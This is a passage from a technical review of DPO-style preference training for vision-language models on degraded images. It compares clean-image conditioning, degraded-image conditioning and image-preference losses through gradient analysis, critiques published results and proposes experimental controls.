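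None of these filters corrects a reversed pair. *RemoteShield* (2026), a method for satellite and aerial images, corrects such pairs by ignoring which image each response came from. It scores responses to clean and perturbed versions of the same task, then takes the highest-scoring one as preferred and the lowest-scoring one as rejected. For the sales table, a response of 17 would be preferred even if the model gave it for the shrunken copy and answered 12 for the clean one. The scoring rule has to be more reliable than the assumption it replaces, that the clean image produces the better response. On HiTab at 10 percent, that assumption was right 89 percent of the time when exactly one response was correct.

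## Which image the model should see during preference training

Anyone building a preference pair must also choose which image the model receives while training compares the responses. Three designs are possible, and they should affect accuracy on degraded images quite differently.

For the sales table, write *v* for the clean image and *v′* for the shrunken copy. The preferred response *y<sub>w</sub>* is "48 minus 31 is 17" and the rejected response *y<sub>l</sub>* is "43 minus 31 is 12". Let Δ(*y*, *v*) be the change that training has made to the log-probability of response *y* given image *v*:

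$$\Delta(y,v) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x,v) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x,v)$$

In their basic form, all three designs use the loss −log σ(β*m*) and differ only in the gap *m* that training widens.

| Design | Gap *m* | Direct effect of training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean-image conditioning | Δ(*y<sub>w</sub>*, *v*) − Δ(*y<sub>l</sub>*, *v*) | Favours 48 over 43 on the clean table |
| Degraded-image conditioning | Δ(*y<sub>w</sub>*, *v′*) − Δ(*y<sub>l</sub>*, *v′*) | Favours 48 over 43 on the shrunken table |
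| Image preference | Δ(*y<sub>w</sub>*, *v*) − Δ(*y<sub>w</sub>*, *v′*) | Makes 48 more likely on the clean table than on the shrunken one |

### Training on the clean image

Huang and colleagues use clean-image conditioning. The degraded image supplies the rejected response and plays no further part. The derivative of −log σ(*z*) is −σ(−*z*), and the reference model is frozen, so the gradient of the loss is

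$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x,v) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x,v)\big]$$

The factor σ(−β*m*) weights the pair. With β at 0.1, it falls from 0.5 at the start to 0.12 at a gap of 20 and 0.02 at a gap of 40, so the update shrinks as the model learns to separate the two responses. SFT has no such factor, and its gradient, −∇ log π<sub>θ</sub>(*y<sub>w</sub>* | *x*, *v*), becomes small only once the model gives nearly every token of the response a probability close to 1.

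The bracket also shows how shared opening words cancel. Each log-probability is a sum over tokens, so if the responses have the same first *k* tokens, those terms disappear:

$$\sum_{t>k} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{w,t} \mid x,v,y_{w,<t}) \;-\; \sum_{t>k} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{l,t} \mid x,v,y_{l,<t})$$

Suppose the model writes numbers one digit at a time. Both responses start with "4", so that token's contribution to the gradient cancels. The next token is "8" in one response and "3" in the other. A token's log-probability is its raw score, or logit, minus a normalising term that all the candidate tokens share. Because the preceding text is the same in both responses, that term cancels too, leaving the gradient of logit("8") − logit("3"). SFT would raise "8" against every other token, and would also train on the opening "4".

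After the point where the two responses first differ, their gradients only partly cancel. Both responses continue with "minus 31 is", but one follows 48 and the other follows 43, so the gradients are similar but not equal. Training also has a small unwanted effect on the last digits. It lowers the probability of "12", the right answer to 43 minus 31, because "12" belongs to the rejected response. DPO gives the whole response one label, so it can't separate the misreading from the correct arithmetic that followed it.

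### Why robustness does not follow directly

With clean-image conditioning, the model never sees a degraded image during training. Any effect on degraded images has to come through weights that the model uses for both. Let *g*(*u*) be the gradient of log π<sub>θ</sub>(*y<sub>w</sub>* | *x*, *u*) − log π<sub>θ</sub>(*y<sub>l</sub>* | *x*, *u*) for an image *u*. A small step of plain gradient descent on the clean image, with learning rate η, changes the log-odds of the right response on the shrunken copy by about

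$$\eta\,\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\; g(v)\cdot g(v')$$

The dot product is positive if the same changes to the weights would favour the right response on both images. It is near zero if the weights used for sharp digits hardly matter for blurry ones, and it can be negative. The loss does not determine which case holds.

There is also reason to expect harm. In the earlier toy case, the model can tell whether the top row outsold the bottom row from either the digits or the row shading, but only the shading is visible on the shrunken copy. The shading gives the same answer at both sizes, so if the two answers differ, the clean-image response must have followed the digits. Every pair with different answers then teaches the model to rely on the digits rather than the shading. By comparison, only 54 percent of the responses that rejection sampling kept in this case had used the digits. If reliance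 on fine detail were the main danger, this kind of preference training should do more harm than SFT.

However, label-free and label-based DPO both beat SFT on nearly every test at 10 percent resolution, so reliance on fine detail is unlikely to explain the difference between the two methods. These datasets may, though, contain few coarse cues as useful as the shading in the example.

Huang and colleagues explain their results differently, arguing that penalising the weaker response on the clean image teaches the model to use visual evidence better, and that the model gains "genuine robustness to degraded visual inputs". As support, they point out that training hardly changed scores on MathVision, where image detail matters little.

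If the gains came from better use of fine detail, the datasets that depend most on fine detail should gain most. The next table compares each dataset's score for the 7B model with its average gain across the six DPO models.

| Test set | Untuned model's loss from shrinking | Average DPO gain, clean images | Average DPO gain, shrunken images |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiTab | 34.5 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| WikiTQ | 26.4 | 1.7 | 8.1 |
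| GQA | 6.6 | 4.2 | 4.8 |

GQA depends least on resolution and gained most on clean images. On HiTab, which depends most on resolution, the models gained slightly less on shrunken tables than on clean ones. Only WikiTQ fits the claim of extra robustness, and SFT raised the scores on shrunken WikiTQ tables too. Huang and colleagues also cite GQA, where label-free training on HiTab raised scores by 3.40 points on shrunken images and 2.10 on clean ones. The 1.30-point difference is smaller than its standard error of about 2.1.

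Measuring how much of the general improvement carries over to degraded images is easy and requires no new training. Using stored pairs from held-out questions, a tester can give the shrunken image to the model from before DPO and the model from after it, then compare their log-odds for the preferred response. If DPO raises the log-odds on clean images but not on shrunken ones, the model has learned something it can use only when the image is sharp.

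### Training on the degraded image

Conditioning on degraded images directly trains the model to handle them. In the gradient, *v′* replaces *v* throughout, and the first-order effect on the shrunken copy becomes ηβσ(−β*m*) times *g*(*v′*) · *g*(*v′*). The dot product is a squared length, so it can't be negative. A small enough step therefore always favours the preferred response on the image used for training, though not necessarily on other degraded images.

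Zhang and colleagues use this loss for part of P²-DPO. They add Gaussian noise to an image and let the untuned model answer, which gives the rejected response. The preferred response comes mainly from the clean image, with a correction at each token:

$$(1+\lambda)\,\text{logit}_{\text{clean}} - \lambda\,\text{logit}_{\text{noisy}}, \qquad \lambda = 0.1$$

Suppose the clean image gives "8" a logit of 2.0 and "3" a logit of 1.5, while the noisy image gives them 1.0 and 1.6. The correction increases the lead of "8" from 0.5 to 0.61. It favours tokens that the clean image supports more than the noisy one does, but applies only to tokens that are plausible given the clean image. The model then trains on both responses with the noisy image as input.

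A stronger model, Qwen3-Max, checked 5,733 of the method's pairs against human-written answers and judged 510 faulty, either because the preferred response was poor or because the rejected one was better. Filtering removed 236 of these, leaving about 5 percent of the final training pairs in doubt.

On POPE, the trained LLaVA-1.5-7B scored over 4 F1 points higher than the untuned model at a noise level of 0.20. The lead was clearest at low and moderate noise, and all the models declined when the noise was heavy. This is what one would expect if training helps the model use information that survives the noise. Zhang and colleagues also show examples in which the trained model correctly says that objects are absent from motion-blurred pictures, but they give no scores for blur.

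P²-DPO combines all three designs, so its results are hard to credit to the noisy conditioning image alone. In its zoom pairs, the preferred response was written with an extra close-up and the rejected one with part of the image erased, but the model trains on both with the original image. An added "calibration loss" makes the preferred response more likely with the close-up and less likely with the erased region, which is a form of image preference. The ablations below use ordinary images. HallusionBench is a set of questions designed to provoke hallucinations.

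| Training of LLaVA-1.5-7B | POPE F1 | HallusionBench accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.10 | 48.16 |
| DPO on human-corrected pairs | 86.38 | 51.31 |
| P²-DPO, noise pairs only | 85.84 | 51.10 |
| P²-DPO, zoom pairs only | 85.27 | 52.10 |
| P²-DPO without the calibration loss | 86.17 | 53.41 |
| P²-DPO with fixed weights for the two kinds of pair | 86.68 | 52.70 |
| Full P²-DPO | 87.42 | 55.62 |

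Each part helps on clean images, and the noise pairs work better with the zoom pairs than alone. But Zhang and colleagues did not repeat the ablations on noisy images, where the noise pairs should matter most. They also did not train an SFT model. Fine-tuning on the preferred responses with noisy images as input would have shown whether the model needs the rejected responses or only needs practice with noise.

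### Do responses from other sources give vanishing gradients?

Zhang and colleagues claim that a pair loses its weight in training if its preferred response is off-policy, that is, one the reference model would almost never write. This can't be true at the start of training, when every pair has a weight of one half. They also argue that DPO can never teach a response that the reference model gives zero probability, but a language model's output layer never assigns exactly zero.

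The weight can still nearly vanish later in training. Suppose a short preferred response starts with a log-probability of −60 and the rejected response's log-probability doesn't change. With β at 0.1, the weight has fallen to 0.02 by the time the preferred response's log-probability has risen by 40, to −20. The model would still write that response only about once in 500 million attempts. DPO can thus give a pair very little weight while the preferred response is still very unlikely. A response that starts at −12 doesn't have this problem, because its log-probability can rise by at most 12.

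Their results show that the gradients did not vanish in practice. Of the pairs they tested, the human-corrected ones fit the untuned model by far the worst, with an average score of −58.52 against 45.58 for the noise pairs. DPO on the human-corrected pairs still raised POPE by 1.28 points, more than the noise pairs did alone.

They also argue that pairs from clean and degraded images produce larger gradients in the parts of the model that handle vision. Their proof scores both responses on the original image, so it doesn't cover the loss they use for noise pairs. It also assumes that the rejected response contributes a small gradient. For a misread digit on a clear image, that gradient is likely to be large, because the derivative of a token's log-probability with respect to its own logit is 1 − *p*, where *p* is the token's probability. This derivative is largest when the token is improbable.

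### When training on degraded images rewards guessing

Preferring the clean-image response makes sense only if the degraded image still contains enough information to produce it. Suppose the shrunken sales table no longer distinguishes 48 from 43, and the untuned model guesses each half the time. Suppose too that 48 is the true figure in 70 percent of such tables. Among the pairs in which the guess was wrong, 70 percent prefer 48 and 30 percent prefer 43. The average loss is

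$$-0.7\,\log\sigma(\beta m) - 0.3\,\log\sigma(-\beta m)$$

where *m* is now the gap in favour of 48. The loss is lowest when σ(β*m*) = 0.7, or β*m* ≈ 0.85. With β at 0.1, *m* is about 8.5, and the odds of writing 48 rather than 43 rise almost 4,800-fold. The evidence supports odds of only 7 to 3, which is where SFT on the same clean-image responses would settle. DPO would leave the model almost certain of a number that it can't read.

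If the model's guesses matched the true frequencies, the two kinds of pair would be equally common (0.7 × 0.3 each) and DPO would not change the odds. So the damage depends on how closely the untuned model's guesses match those frequencies.

Pairs in which the model admits that it can't read the image are worse. If its response to the shrunken table is "the figure is illegible" and the preferred response, from the clean image, is "48 minus 31 is 17", the pair teaches it to state a number. No pair teaches it to admit that it can't read one. Accuracy may even rise, since guesses are sometimes right and admissions always count as wrong.

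A simple safeguard is to sample several responses to each degraded image and keep the question only if at least one is right. A lucky guess can pass this filter, so it suits open questions better than yes-or-no ones. The best degradation may also be milder when the model sees the degraded image during preference training than when it sees the clean one. Shrinking images to 10 percent gave Huang and colleagues the most reliable preferences, but it left many tables unreadable. At 20 percent, the untuned 7B model still answered 56.5 percent of the HiTab questions correctly, so more of the pairs would teach it to give answers it can read from the image.

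### Keeping the answer fixed and rejecting the image

The third design came from a different concern. A model can often tell a good response from a bad one by the text alone, so DPO may teach it little about the picture. *mDPO* (2024) therefore adds a comparison in which "the image is the only variable". The response stays the same, and the model has to make it more probable with the original image than with a less suitable one. The gradient is

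$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x,v) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x,v')\big]$$

The minus sign inside the bracket now applies to the right answer. If *v′* is a blurred copy of the sales table, training makes "48 minus 31 is 17" less likely on it. Writing *s*(*u*) for the gradient of log π<sub>θ</sub>(*y<sub>w</sub>* | *x*, *u*), a small step changes the log-probability of the right answer on the blurred copy by about

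$$\eta\,\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\,\big[s(v)\cdot s(v') - s(v')\cdot s(v')\big]$$

When the gradients for the clean and blurred images are equally long, a training step can't raise the right answer's log-probability on the blurred copy. The change is close to zero if the gradients point the same way, because whatever raises the answer on one image raises it on the other, and it is negative otherwise. Long training makes this worse because a right answer that starts at a log-probability of −12 on the clean image can rise by at most 12 there, but it can fall without limit on the blurred copy.

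Making a specific number less likely given the blurred copy is reasonable if the copy is unreadable, and could reduce invented details. But if the copy is still readable, the loss penalizes the model for reading it. Shrinking HiTab tables to 40 percent lowered the untuned 7B model's accuracy by only half a point, so using images of that size as the rejected ones would mostly penalize correct reading. This design could easily make a model more sensitive to degradation.

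*mDPO* also adds an anchoring term, which stops the preferred response from becoming less likely given the original image. The term does not apply to the degraded image.

### What the studies of image preference measured

In *Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs*, Luo, Cao and colleagues (2025) introduced Image-DPO, whose rejected images come closest to degraded inputs. They had the model generate questions and answers about new and edited pictures, then made the rejected images by heavily blurring the pictures, coarsely pixelating them or changing one object. They trained LLaVA-1.5 on 800,000 pairs.

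The main test, ViLP, has 600 questions about unusual pictures, such as a ring-shaped football, where the obvious answer is wrong. A misleading fact comes before each question. Image-DPO raised the 7B model's accuracy from 29.67 to 34.17 percent, which is 27 more correct answers and about 1.7 standard errors. The 13B model rose from 35.33 to 38.17 percent. Both models also improved on NaturalBench, a test of visual reasoning, and mentioned fewer objects that weren't in the image. Another VLM, Cambrian-8B, rose from 8.67 to 20.83 percent on ViLP. But before training, it failed to give the required one-word answer 62 percent of the time, so it may have learned mostly to follow the format.

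Luo and colleagues tested existing models on blurred, pixelated and shrunken ViLP pictures, and accuracy on the unusual pictures fell quickly. Their results for models trained with Image-DPO come from undegraded pictures. Testing those models on the degraded pictures would be simple and would show whether the loss has the side effect that its gradient suggests.

The Image-DPO loss in the main text compares the ratios π<sub>θ</sub>/π<sub>ref</sub> directly, without logarithms. This is probably a misprint, because the appendix derivation includes logarithms in its middle steps and omits them only in the last line. Implementing the formula as printed would still change the training. Suppose the right answer's log-probability has risen by 1 on the clean image and fallen by 3 on the blurred one. The gap is 4 with logarithms and e<sup>1</sup> − e<sup>−3</sup>, or 2.67, without them. The first update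 is the same either way, because all ratios start at 1. By the point in this example, however, the printed version multiplies the gradient on the blurred image by a ratio that has dropped to 0.05, so it almost stops lowering the right answer's probability there. The logarithmic version keeps lowering it, which makes it riskier for accuracy on degraded images.

The theory behind the loss is also looser than it looks. In ordinary DPO, the term *Z* cancels because both responses have the same prompt. Here the images differ, so log *Z*(*x*, *v*) − log *Z*(*x*, *v′*) remains. Write *A* for the part of the score that training can change and *B* for this leftover part. Luo and colleagues use the inequality

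$$-\log\sigma(A+B) \;\le\; -\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(2A) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(2B)$$

and drop the last term because training can't affect it. That is fine for minimising the right-hand side. But they then state that the remaining loss is itself an upper bound, which is false in general. With *A* = 5 and *B* = −10, the left-hand side is about 5 while −log σ(2*A*) is almost zero.

Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *PEA-DPO*, choose rejected images more carefully. They hide a random 9 percent of a picture, repeat this 30 times, and keep the copy that the image encoder CLIP finds least similar to the original. The aim is to remove the part that matters most. They combine image preference with ordinary preference training on responses, and replace the smooth loss with a cut-off. The image term is

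$$\max\!\Big(0,\; 4.5 - \frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x,v) - \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x,v')}{|y_w|}\Big)$$

where |*y<sub>w</sub>*| is the number of tokens. The gradient keeps its full strength until the gap reaches 4.5 per token and then stops. That is a very demanding target. A log-probability can't exceed zero, so the right response must average −4.5 or less per token on the masked image, a typical probability of about 1 percent for each token. For "48 minus 31 is 17", this includes words such as "minus" and "is", which hardly depend on the picture. The cut-off will therefore seldom be reached, and what limits the damage is the small weight of 0.2 on the image term.

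In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the method cut the share of descriptions that mention an absent object from 53.6 to 4.3 percent on Object HalBench. On AMBER, the descriptions also covered fewer of the objects that were present, 46.7 percent instead of 51.0. Feng and colleagues think the model has become more cautious. Caution might help with unreadable pictures but would reduce accuracy on poor but readable ones. They did not test degraded inputs.

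In their comparison of rejected images, the score on MMHal-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers to 96 questions from 0 to 6, was 3.03 with their masks, 2.90 with a completely black image and 2.47 with a rotated one. A rotated picture still contains the answer, so rejecting it trains the model to lower the probability of an answer that the image supports. On AMBER, however, rotation and the black image gave nearly the same hallucination rate. A black image still seems the safer choice for degraded inputs, because it lowers the probability of the right answer only when the image contains no information.

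Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025) further object, in *Symmetrical Visual Contrastive Optimization*, that corrupted pictures look unnatural, so a model can satisfy the loss by detecting the corruption without examining any detail that the answer mentions. This shortcut would be especially harmful on degraded images, because blur alone would make the model distrust a correct reading.

They also ran *mDPO* themselves. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, ordinary DPO raised accuracy on TextVQA, which asks about text in photographs, from 46.4 to 49.2 percent, while *mDPO* on the same data lowered it to 41.7. On a second model, the two methods were within 0.3 points of each other. The drop on the first model was measured on clean photographs, so it doesn't measure sensitivity to degradation, but it is a warning for anyone whose images contain text.

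Their alternative uses two natural-looking pictures that differ in one detail, such as a dog in one and a cat in the other. Each picture has its own correct response and serves as the rejected image for the other's response. This improved LLaVA-1.5-7B by an average of 12.2 percent, compared with 1.4 percent for *mDPO* with the same pictures. On the second model, removing this symmetry cut the gain from 8.6 to 6.0 percent, while SFT on both sets of correct responses left the model 2.0 percent below its starting point.

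The same idea could make image preference safer for degraded inputs if each degraded image also had its own correct response. If a sales table is too degraded to read, the correct response is that the figures are illegible. A degraded table that is still readable should get the same answer as the clean one, 17, and its image should not be rejected.

### Comparing the designs

The studies use different models, data and tests, so comparing their scores doesn't show which design is best. A fair comparison would train the same model on the same label-based pairs and change only the conditioning image. It would then test on clean images, on the degradation used for the pairs and on one the model had not seen. One of the designs should mix clean and degraded conditioning images, because a model trained only on degraded inputs could lose accuracy on clean ones.

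Until someone runs that comparison, there is the most direct reason to expect better accuracy on poor but readable images from showing the model degraded images during preference training. If most inputs are clean, showing it clean images is the safer default.

| | Clean-image conditioning | Degraded-image conditioning | Image preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Huang and colleagues | Noise pairs of Zhang and colleagues | *mDPO*, Luo and colleagues, Feng and colleagues |
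| Training raises | Right answer, clean image | Right answer, degraded image | Right answer, clean image |
| Training lowers | Wrong answer, clean image | Wrong answer, degraded image | Right answer, degraded image |
| Expected effect on degraded images | Indirect, and could go either way | Better if the image is readable | Worse if the image is readable, more caution if not |
| Measured on degraded images | Gains at 10% size, mostly no larger than on clean images outside WikiTQ | Over 4 F1 points ahead of the untuned model at noise 0.20, with other losses also in use | No scores for the trained models of Luo and colleagues or Feng and colleagues |
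| Main risk | Reliance on fine detail | Confident guessing | Distrust of blurred but readable images |

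## How to check that a gain comes from the image contrast

In the experiments by Huang and colleagues, DPO beat SFT on both clean and degraded images. But the contrast between a clean and a degraded image is only one of at least five differences between the two methods, and each difference needs its own control.

| What differs | SFT | Label-based DPO | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | None | One in every pair | DPO on right and wrong responses to clean images, compared with SFT |
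| Limit on drift | None | Reference model | SFT with a KL penalty |
| Training questions | Right on the clean image | Right on the clean image, wrong on the degraded copy | SFT on the questions that DPO used |
| Response length | No comparison | Rejected responses tend to be longer | Pairs of equal length |
| Image contrast | None | Source of every rejected response | The same clean-image DPO, compared with degraded-image DPO |

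The easiest control to run is the one for training questions, but Huang and colleagues don't report it. Label-based DPO used 2,841 HiTab questions that the model answered correctly at full size but got wrong when the table was shrunk, so they depend on legible detail. These questions might also make better data for SFT.

### DPO without degraded images

Huang and colleagues ran DPO on clean images only. They sampled several responses to each clean image, marked a correct one as preferred and a wrong one as rejected, and left the other settings unchanged. For the sales table, the rejected response would be a mistake the model sometimes makes even at full size, such as reading the 2020 column. The results table gives the gains over the untuned model, in percentage points summed over test sets.

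| Model | Training data | Rejected responses from clean images | Rejected responses from degraded images | Share reached without degraded images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | HiTab | 10.21 | 10.23 | 100% |
| 7B | VQA v2 | 8.34 | 10.39 | 80% |
| 7B | GQA | 9.12 | 12.84 | 71% |
| 3B | HiTab | 9.42 | 10.10 | 93% |
| 3B | VQA v2 | 8.50 | 9.85 | 86% |
| 3B | GQA | 8.91 | 10.95 | 81% |

Most of the gain therefore does not depend on a degraded image. In their discussion, Huang and colleagues compare 10.23 with 8.34, but these numbers come from different training sets, and the comparison makes the image contrast look more important for the 7B model than it was with HiTab training.

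The totals also probably all leave out WikiTQ. Huang and colleagues describe them as sums over all the test sets, but the 3B model trained on HiTab with degraded images gained 12.90 points on WikiTQ alone, more than its total of 10.10. The other two 3B totals are also smaller than the WikiTQ gain. The 7B model trained on HiTab gained 3.47 on HiTab, 3.50 on WikiTQ, 3.55 on VQA v2, 2.95 on GQA and 0.26 on MathVision. These gains add up to 13.73, but without WikiTQ they add up to exactly the reported 10.23. Adding WikiTQ back for the 3B model changes the shares only slightly, to 91, 87 and 84 percent.

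All six comparisons favour degraded images, so a small real advantage is plausible. But the sampling error of each difference is about 2.9 points if the scores are independent, and even the largest difference is only 3.72 points.

Even a real advantage might not come from the image contrast, because the two versions of DPO learn from different questions. Suppose that on clean images the model answers one question correctly 95 percent of the time and another 50 percent of the time. Eight samples will include both a right and a wrong response 34 percent of the time for the first question and 99 percent for the second. Now suppose the model is right 20 percent of the time on the shrunken copy of either image. Sampling one response to each version then gives a right answer on the clean image and a wrong one on the copy 76 percent of the time for the first question and 40 percent for the second.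 Clean-image pairs therefore come more often from questions that are hard even when legible, while degraded-image pairs come more often from questions that are easy when legible. Huang and colleagues don't report the number of pairs or the response lengths for the clean-only version, so we can't tell how much the two versions differed in these respects.

The paper also reports no scores on degraded images for the clean-only version. Its claim that the quality contrast produces robustness therefore lacks its most important control, which would require no new training if the models were saved.

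No independent group appears to have repeated the VisualDeltas experiments. The closest evidence comes from *RemoteShield*, a method for satellite and aerial images that was tested on perturbed inputs. Its full version draws candidate responses from both clean and perturbed inputs. Drawing them from only one kind, whether clean or perturbed, led to a larger loss of performance under perturbation and less consistent answers, which supports using both. SFT on the preferred responses also did worse than the full method. However, *RemoteShield* picks the best and worst responses with a scoring rule, whichever image they came from, so its results don't show that "clean beats degraded" is a good rule for labelling pairs.

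### Corrupted inputs, missing images and random images

A model trained with degraded images might improve only because it saw more varied images. Luo and colleagues checked this for Image-DPO, which keeps the answer fixed and treats a corrupted image as the rejected option. They compared it with ordinary DPO on responses, which they call Text-DPO, and with a version of Text-DPO that included corrupted images in training. They ran all the tests on undegraded images.

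| Training of LLaVA-1.5-7B | ViLP, with misleading fact | ViLP, without it | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.67 | 37.67 | 31.1 |
| Text-DPO, original images | 31.34 | 37.83 | – |
| Text-DPO, corrupted images | 31 | 37.5 | 30.3 |
| Image-DPO | 34.17 | 39.33 | 32.3 |

Corrupting the inputs did not improve Text-DPO. Image-DPO beat Text-DPO with corrupted inputs by 3.17 points on the main test, which is about 19 questions out of 600, or 1.2 standard errors. Luo and colleagues conclude that the gain comes from their training objective. The direction of all three scores is consistent with that, but the evidence is weak.

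The Text-DPO control was also at a disadvantage because Luo and colleagues used the same corruptions as in Image-DPO, and one of these changes an object in the picture. If the edit turns a dog into a cat, Image-DPO correctly trains the model to match "dog" with the original image over the edited one, but Text-DPO would train it to prefer the answer "dog" for a picture of a cat. A fairer control would use only blur and pixelation, weak enough to leave the answer visible.

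*BTS* (2026) trains with rejected responses that the model writes without seeing any image, and drops any pair whose rejected response contains the correct answer. As a further control, VisualDeltas could use such blind responses instead of the ones from shrunken tables. If they worked equally well, the useful contrast would be between reading the image and guessing, and the kind of degradation would hardly matter.

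*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) shows how to run such a replacement properly. The researchers trained a model to refuse when the picture doesn't support an answer, using carefully chosen unsuitable pictures. They then replaced these with random ones, having decided in advance what result would justify claiming that random pictures suffice. They also confirmed that the replacement had changed the contrast. The median similarity to the original picture was 0.073 for the random pictures, against 0.384 for the chosen ones from the same domain. The main failure rate barely moved, from 0.178 to 0.180, with a 95 percent interval for the difference from −0.024 to 0.028. But accuracy on real images fell from 51.8 to 48.4 percent, so a contrast that isn't needed to teach the intended behaviour can still affect something else.

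### Why relative signals can help when absolute ones do not

SFT trains the model to copy the preferred response, so that response usually needs to be at least as good as the model's own. DPO learns from the difference between two responses. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) propose that this difference can improve a model even when the preferred response is no better than the model's own and SFT on it would hurt the model or have no effect. Huang and colleagues cite this work as an inspiration.

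The clearest illustration is a toy task with text-only models, in which the "quality" of a response is its number of bold section headings. An untuned Llama model with 3 billion parameters wrote 5.9 on average. SFT on responses with three headings lowered the number to 4.4. DPO that preferred three headings to two raised it to 81.1, far beyond anything in the training data. Reversing the preference lowered it to 1.1, and pairs with three headings each left it at 6.1. The direction of the difference clearly drove the result. (The 81 headings also show how far DPO can overshoot.)

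On ordinary benchmarks the effects were smaller. The scores below are averages over eight of them.

| Model trained | Source of the responses | Untuned | SFT on preferred | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Weaker models | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Weaker models | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Itself (preferred), 3B model (rejected) | 63.9 | 62.7 | 64.3 |

The last row is most like VisualDeltas because the model wrote its own preferred responses. DPO gained only 0.4 points there. Reversing the preference gave 63.2, so the order of the pair still mattered.

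In their main experiment, Geng and colleagues trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, which had already undergone supervised fine-tuning. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote the preferred responses and a 1.5-billion-parameter one wrote the rejected ones. The trained model's average score on 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4, although the 3B model itself scored only 57.5. Training on the original Tülu 3 preference data, with responses from much larger models and ratings by GPT-4o, gave 63.0. Relabelling the Qwen pairs with GPT-4o changed about a fifth of the preferences and gave 62.9, so always preferring the larger model's response was accurate enough.

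Delta learning explains why DPO might beat SFT using only the difference in quality between the preferred and rejected responses. A right and a wrong response to the same clean table also differ in quality, so the theory predicts a gain from the clean-only ablation too. It gives no reason to expect special robustness from training with degraded images.

Geng and colleagues prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, and its condition says something useful about label-free pairs. Let the unit vector θ\* be the perfect classifier. Two imperfect teachers, θ<sub>c</sub> and θ<sub>r</sub>, label random inputs, and the student θ<sub>0</sub> learns to prefer the first teacher's labels. Where the teachers agree, the two terms of the loss cancel. Averaged over the inputs, what remains pushes the student along θ<sub>c</sub> − θ<sub>r</sub>, with both vectors scaled to unit length. If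 α is the cosine between a model and θ\*, this push has a component of α<sub>c</sub> − α<sub>r</sub> towards the truth, which is positive whenever the first teacher is better. The student improves if

$$\kappa = (\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) - \alpha_0\,\langle e_0,\; e_c-e_r\rangle > 0$$

where *e* is the part of each unit vector at right angles to θ\*, which represents that model's errors. Three unrelated models in many dimensions have nearly unrelated errors, so the last term is small and most pairs of teachers help.

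In VisualDeltas, however, the better teacher is the student itself looking at the clean image. Setting θ<sub>c</sub> = θ<sub>0</sub> turns the condition into

$$\rho\,\tan\varphi_r > \tan\varphi_0$$

where φ is each model's angle from the truth (below 90 degrees) and ρ is the cosine between the errors of the student and the weaker teacher. A student at 30 degrees is right 83 percent of the time, and a teacher at 60 degrees is right 67 percent of the time. In that case ρ must exceed one third. If the errors are unrelated, training makes the student worse, because it moves away from a teacher that is often right.

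So the degraded image has to exaggerate the mistakes the model already makes on clean images. Misreading small digits would qualify, but errors that occur only at 10 percent resolution would not. A language model is much more complicated than this classifier, but the idea is easy to check. For the 448 HiTab questions that the 7B model got wrong at both sizes, one can count how often it gave the same wrong answer. Label-based training doesn't depend on this condition in the same way, because the answer key ensures that every pair favours a right answer over a wrong one.

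### How DPO goes wrong, and what to log

The DPO loss can fall while the preferred response becomes less probable. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this likelihood displacement. The lost probability goes to other responses, which is harmful if they are wrong but not if they mean the same thing as the preferred response. For example, no harm is done if probability moves from "48 minus 31 is 17" to "48 − 31 = 17".

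Razin and colleagues produced it with a single prompt and one-word answers. When they trained the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and the probability of "Yes" rose. In a larger experiment, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer one refusal of an unsafe request over another response, and its refusal rate fell from 74.4 to 33.4 percent.

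The cause lies in how a model chooses its next token. Each token has a fixed vector, and its logit is the dot product of that vector with the model's internal state. Training on "8" over "3" moves the state along the difference between the two tokens' vectors. Whatever "8" and "3" have in common cancels, and a third token may match the remaining direction better than "8" does. Some invented numbers for the second digit of the North's sales show the effect:

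| Next digit | Probability before | Change in logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (preferred) | 0.80 | +1 | 0.65 |
| 9 | 0.15 | +2 | 0.33 |
| 3 (rejected) | 0.05 | 0 | 0.02 |

The gap between "8" and "3" has grown, so the loss is lower, but the model now reads the table less accurately.

The theory implies that similar responses cause more displacement. Razin and colleagues measure similarity with the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. With *H<sub>w</sub>* and *H<sub>l</sub>* for the sums of the model's internal vectors over the preferred and rejected responses, the score is

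$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \|H_w\|^2$$

In their refusal experiment, removing the pairs with high scores worked better than adding an SFT term to the loss. Pairs from clean and degraded images are worth checking for high scores because two readings of one table often share most of their words. The score also depends on length. If every token had the same internal vector *h*, a preferred response of *n* tokens and a rejected one of *m* would score *n*(*m* − *n*)‖*h*‖². Longer rejected responses would therefore raise the score, and shrunken tables tend to produce them.

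The same problem occurs in VLMs. In *ACPO*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that when the preferred response loses probability, the model falls back on answers that are likely from the text alone. Their method scales the updates unequally and reverses this loss of probability in InternVL models. If a model falls back on text in this way after training on image pairs, its scores should move towards those of a run without images.

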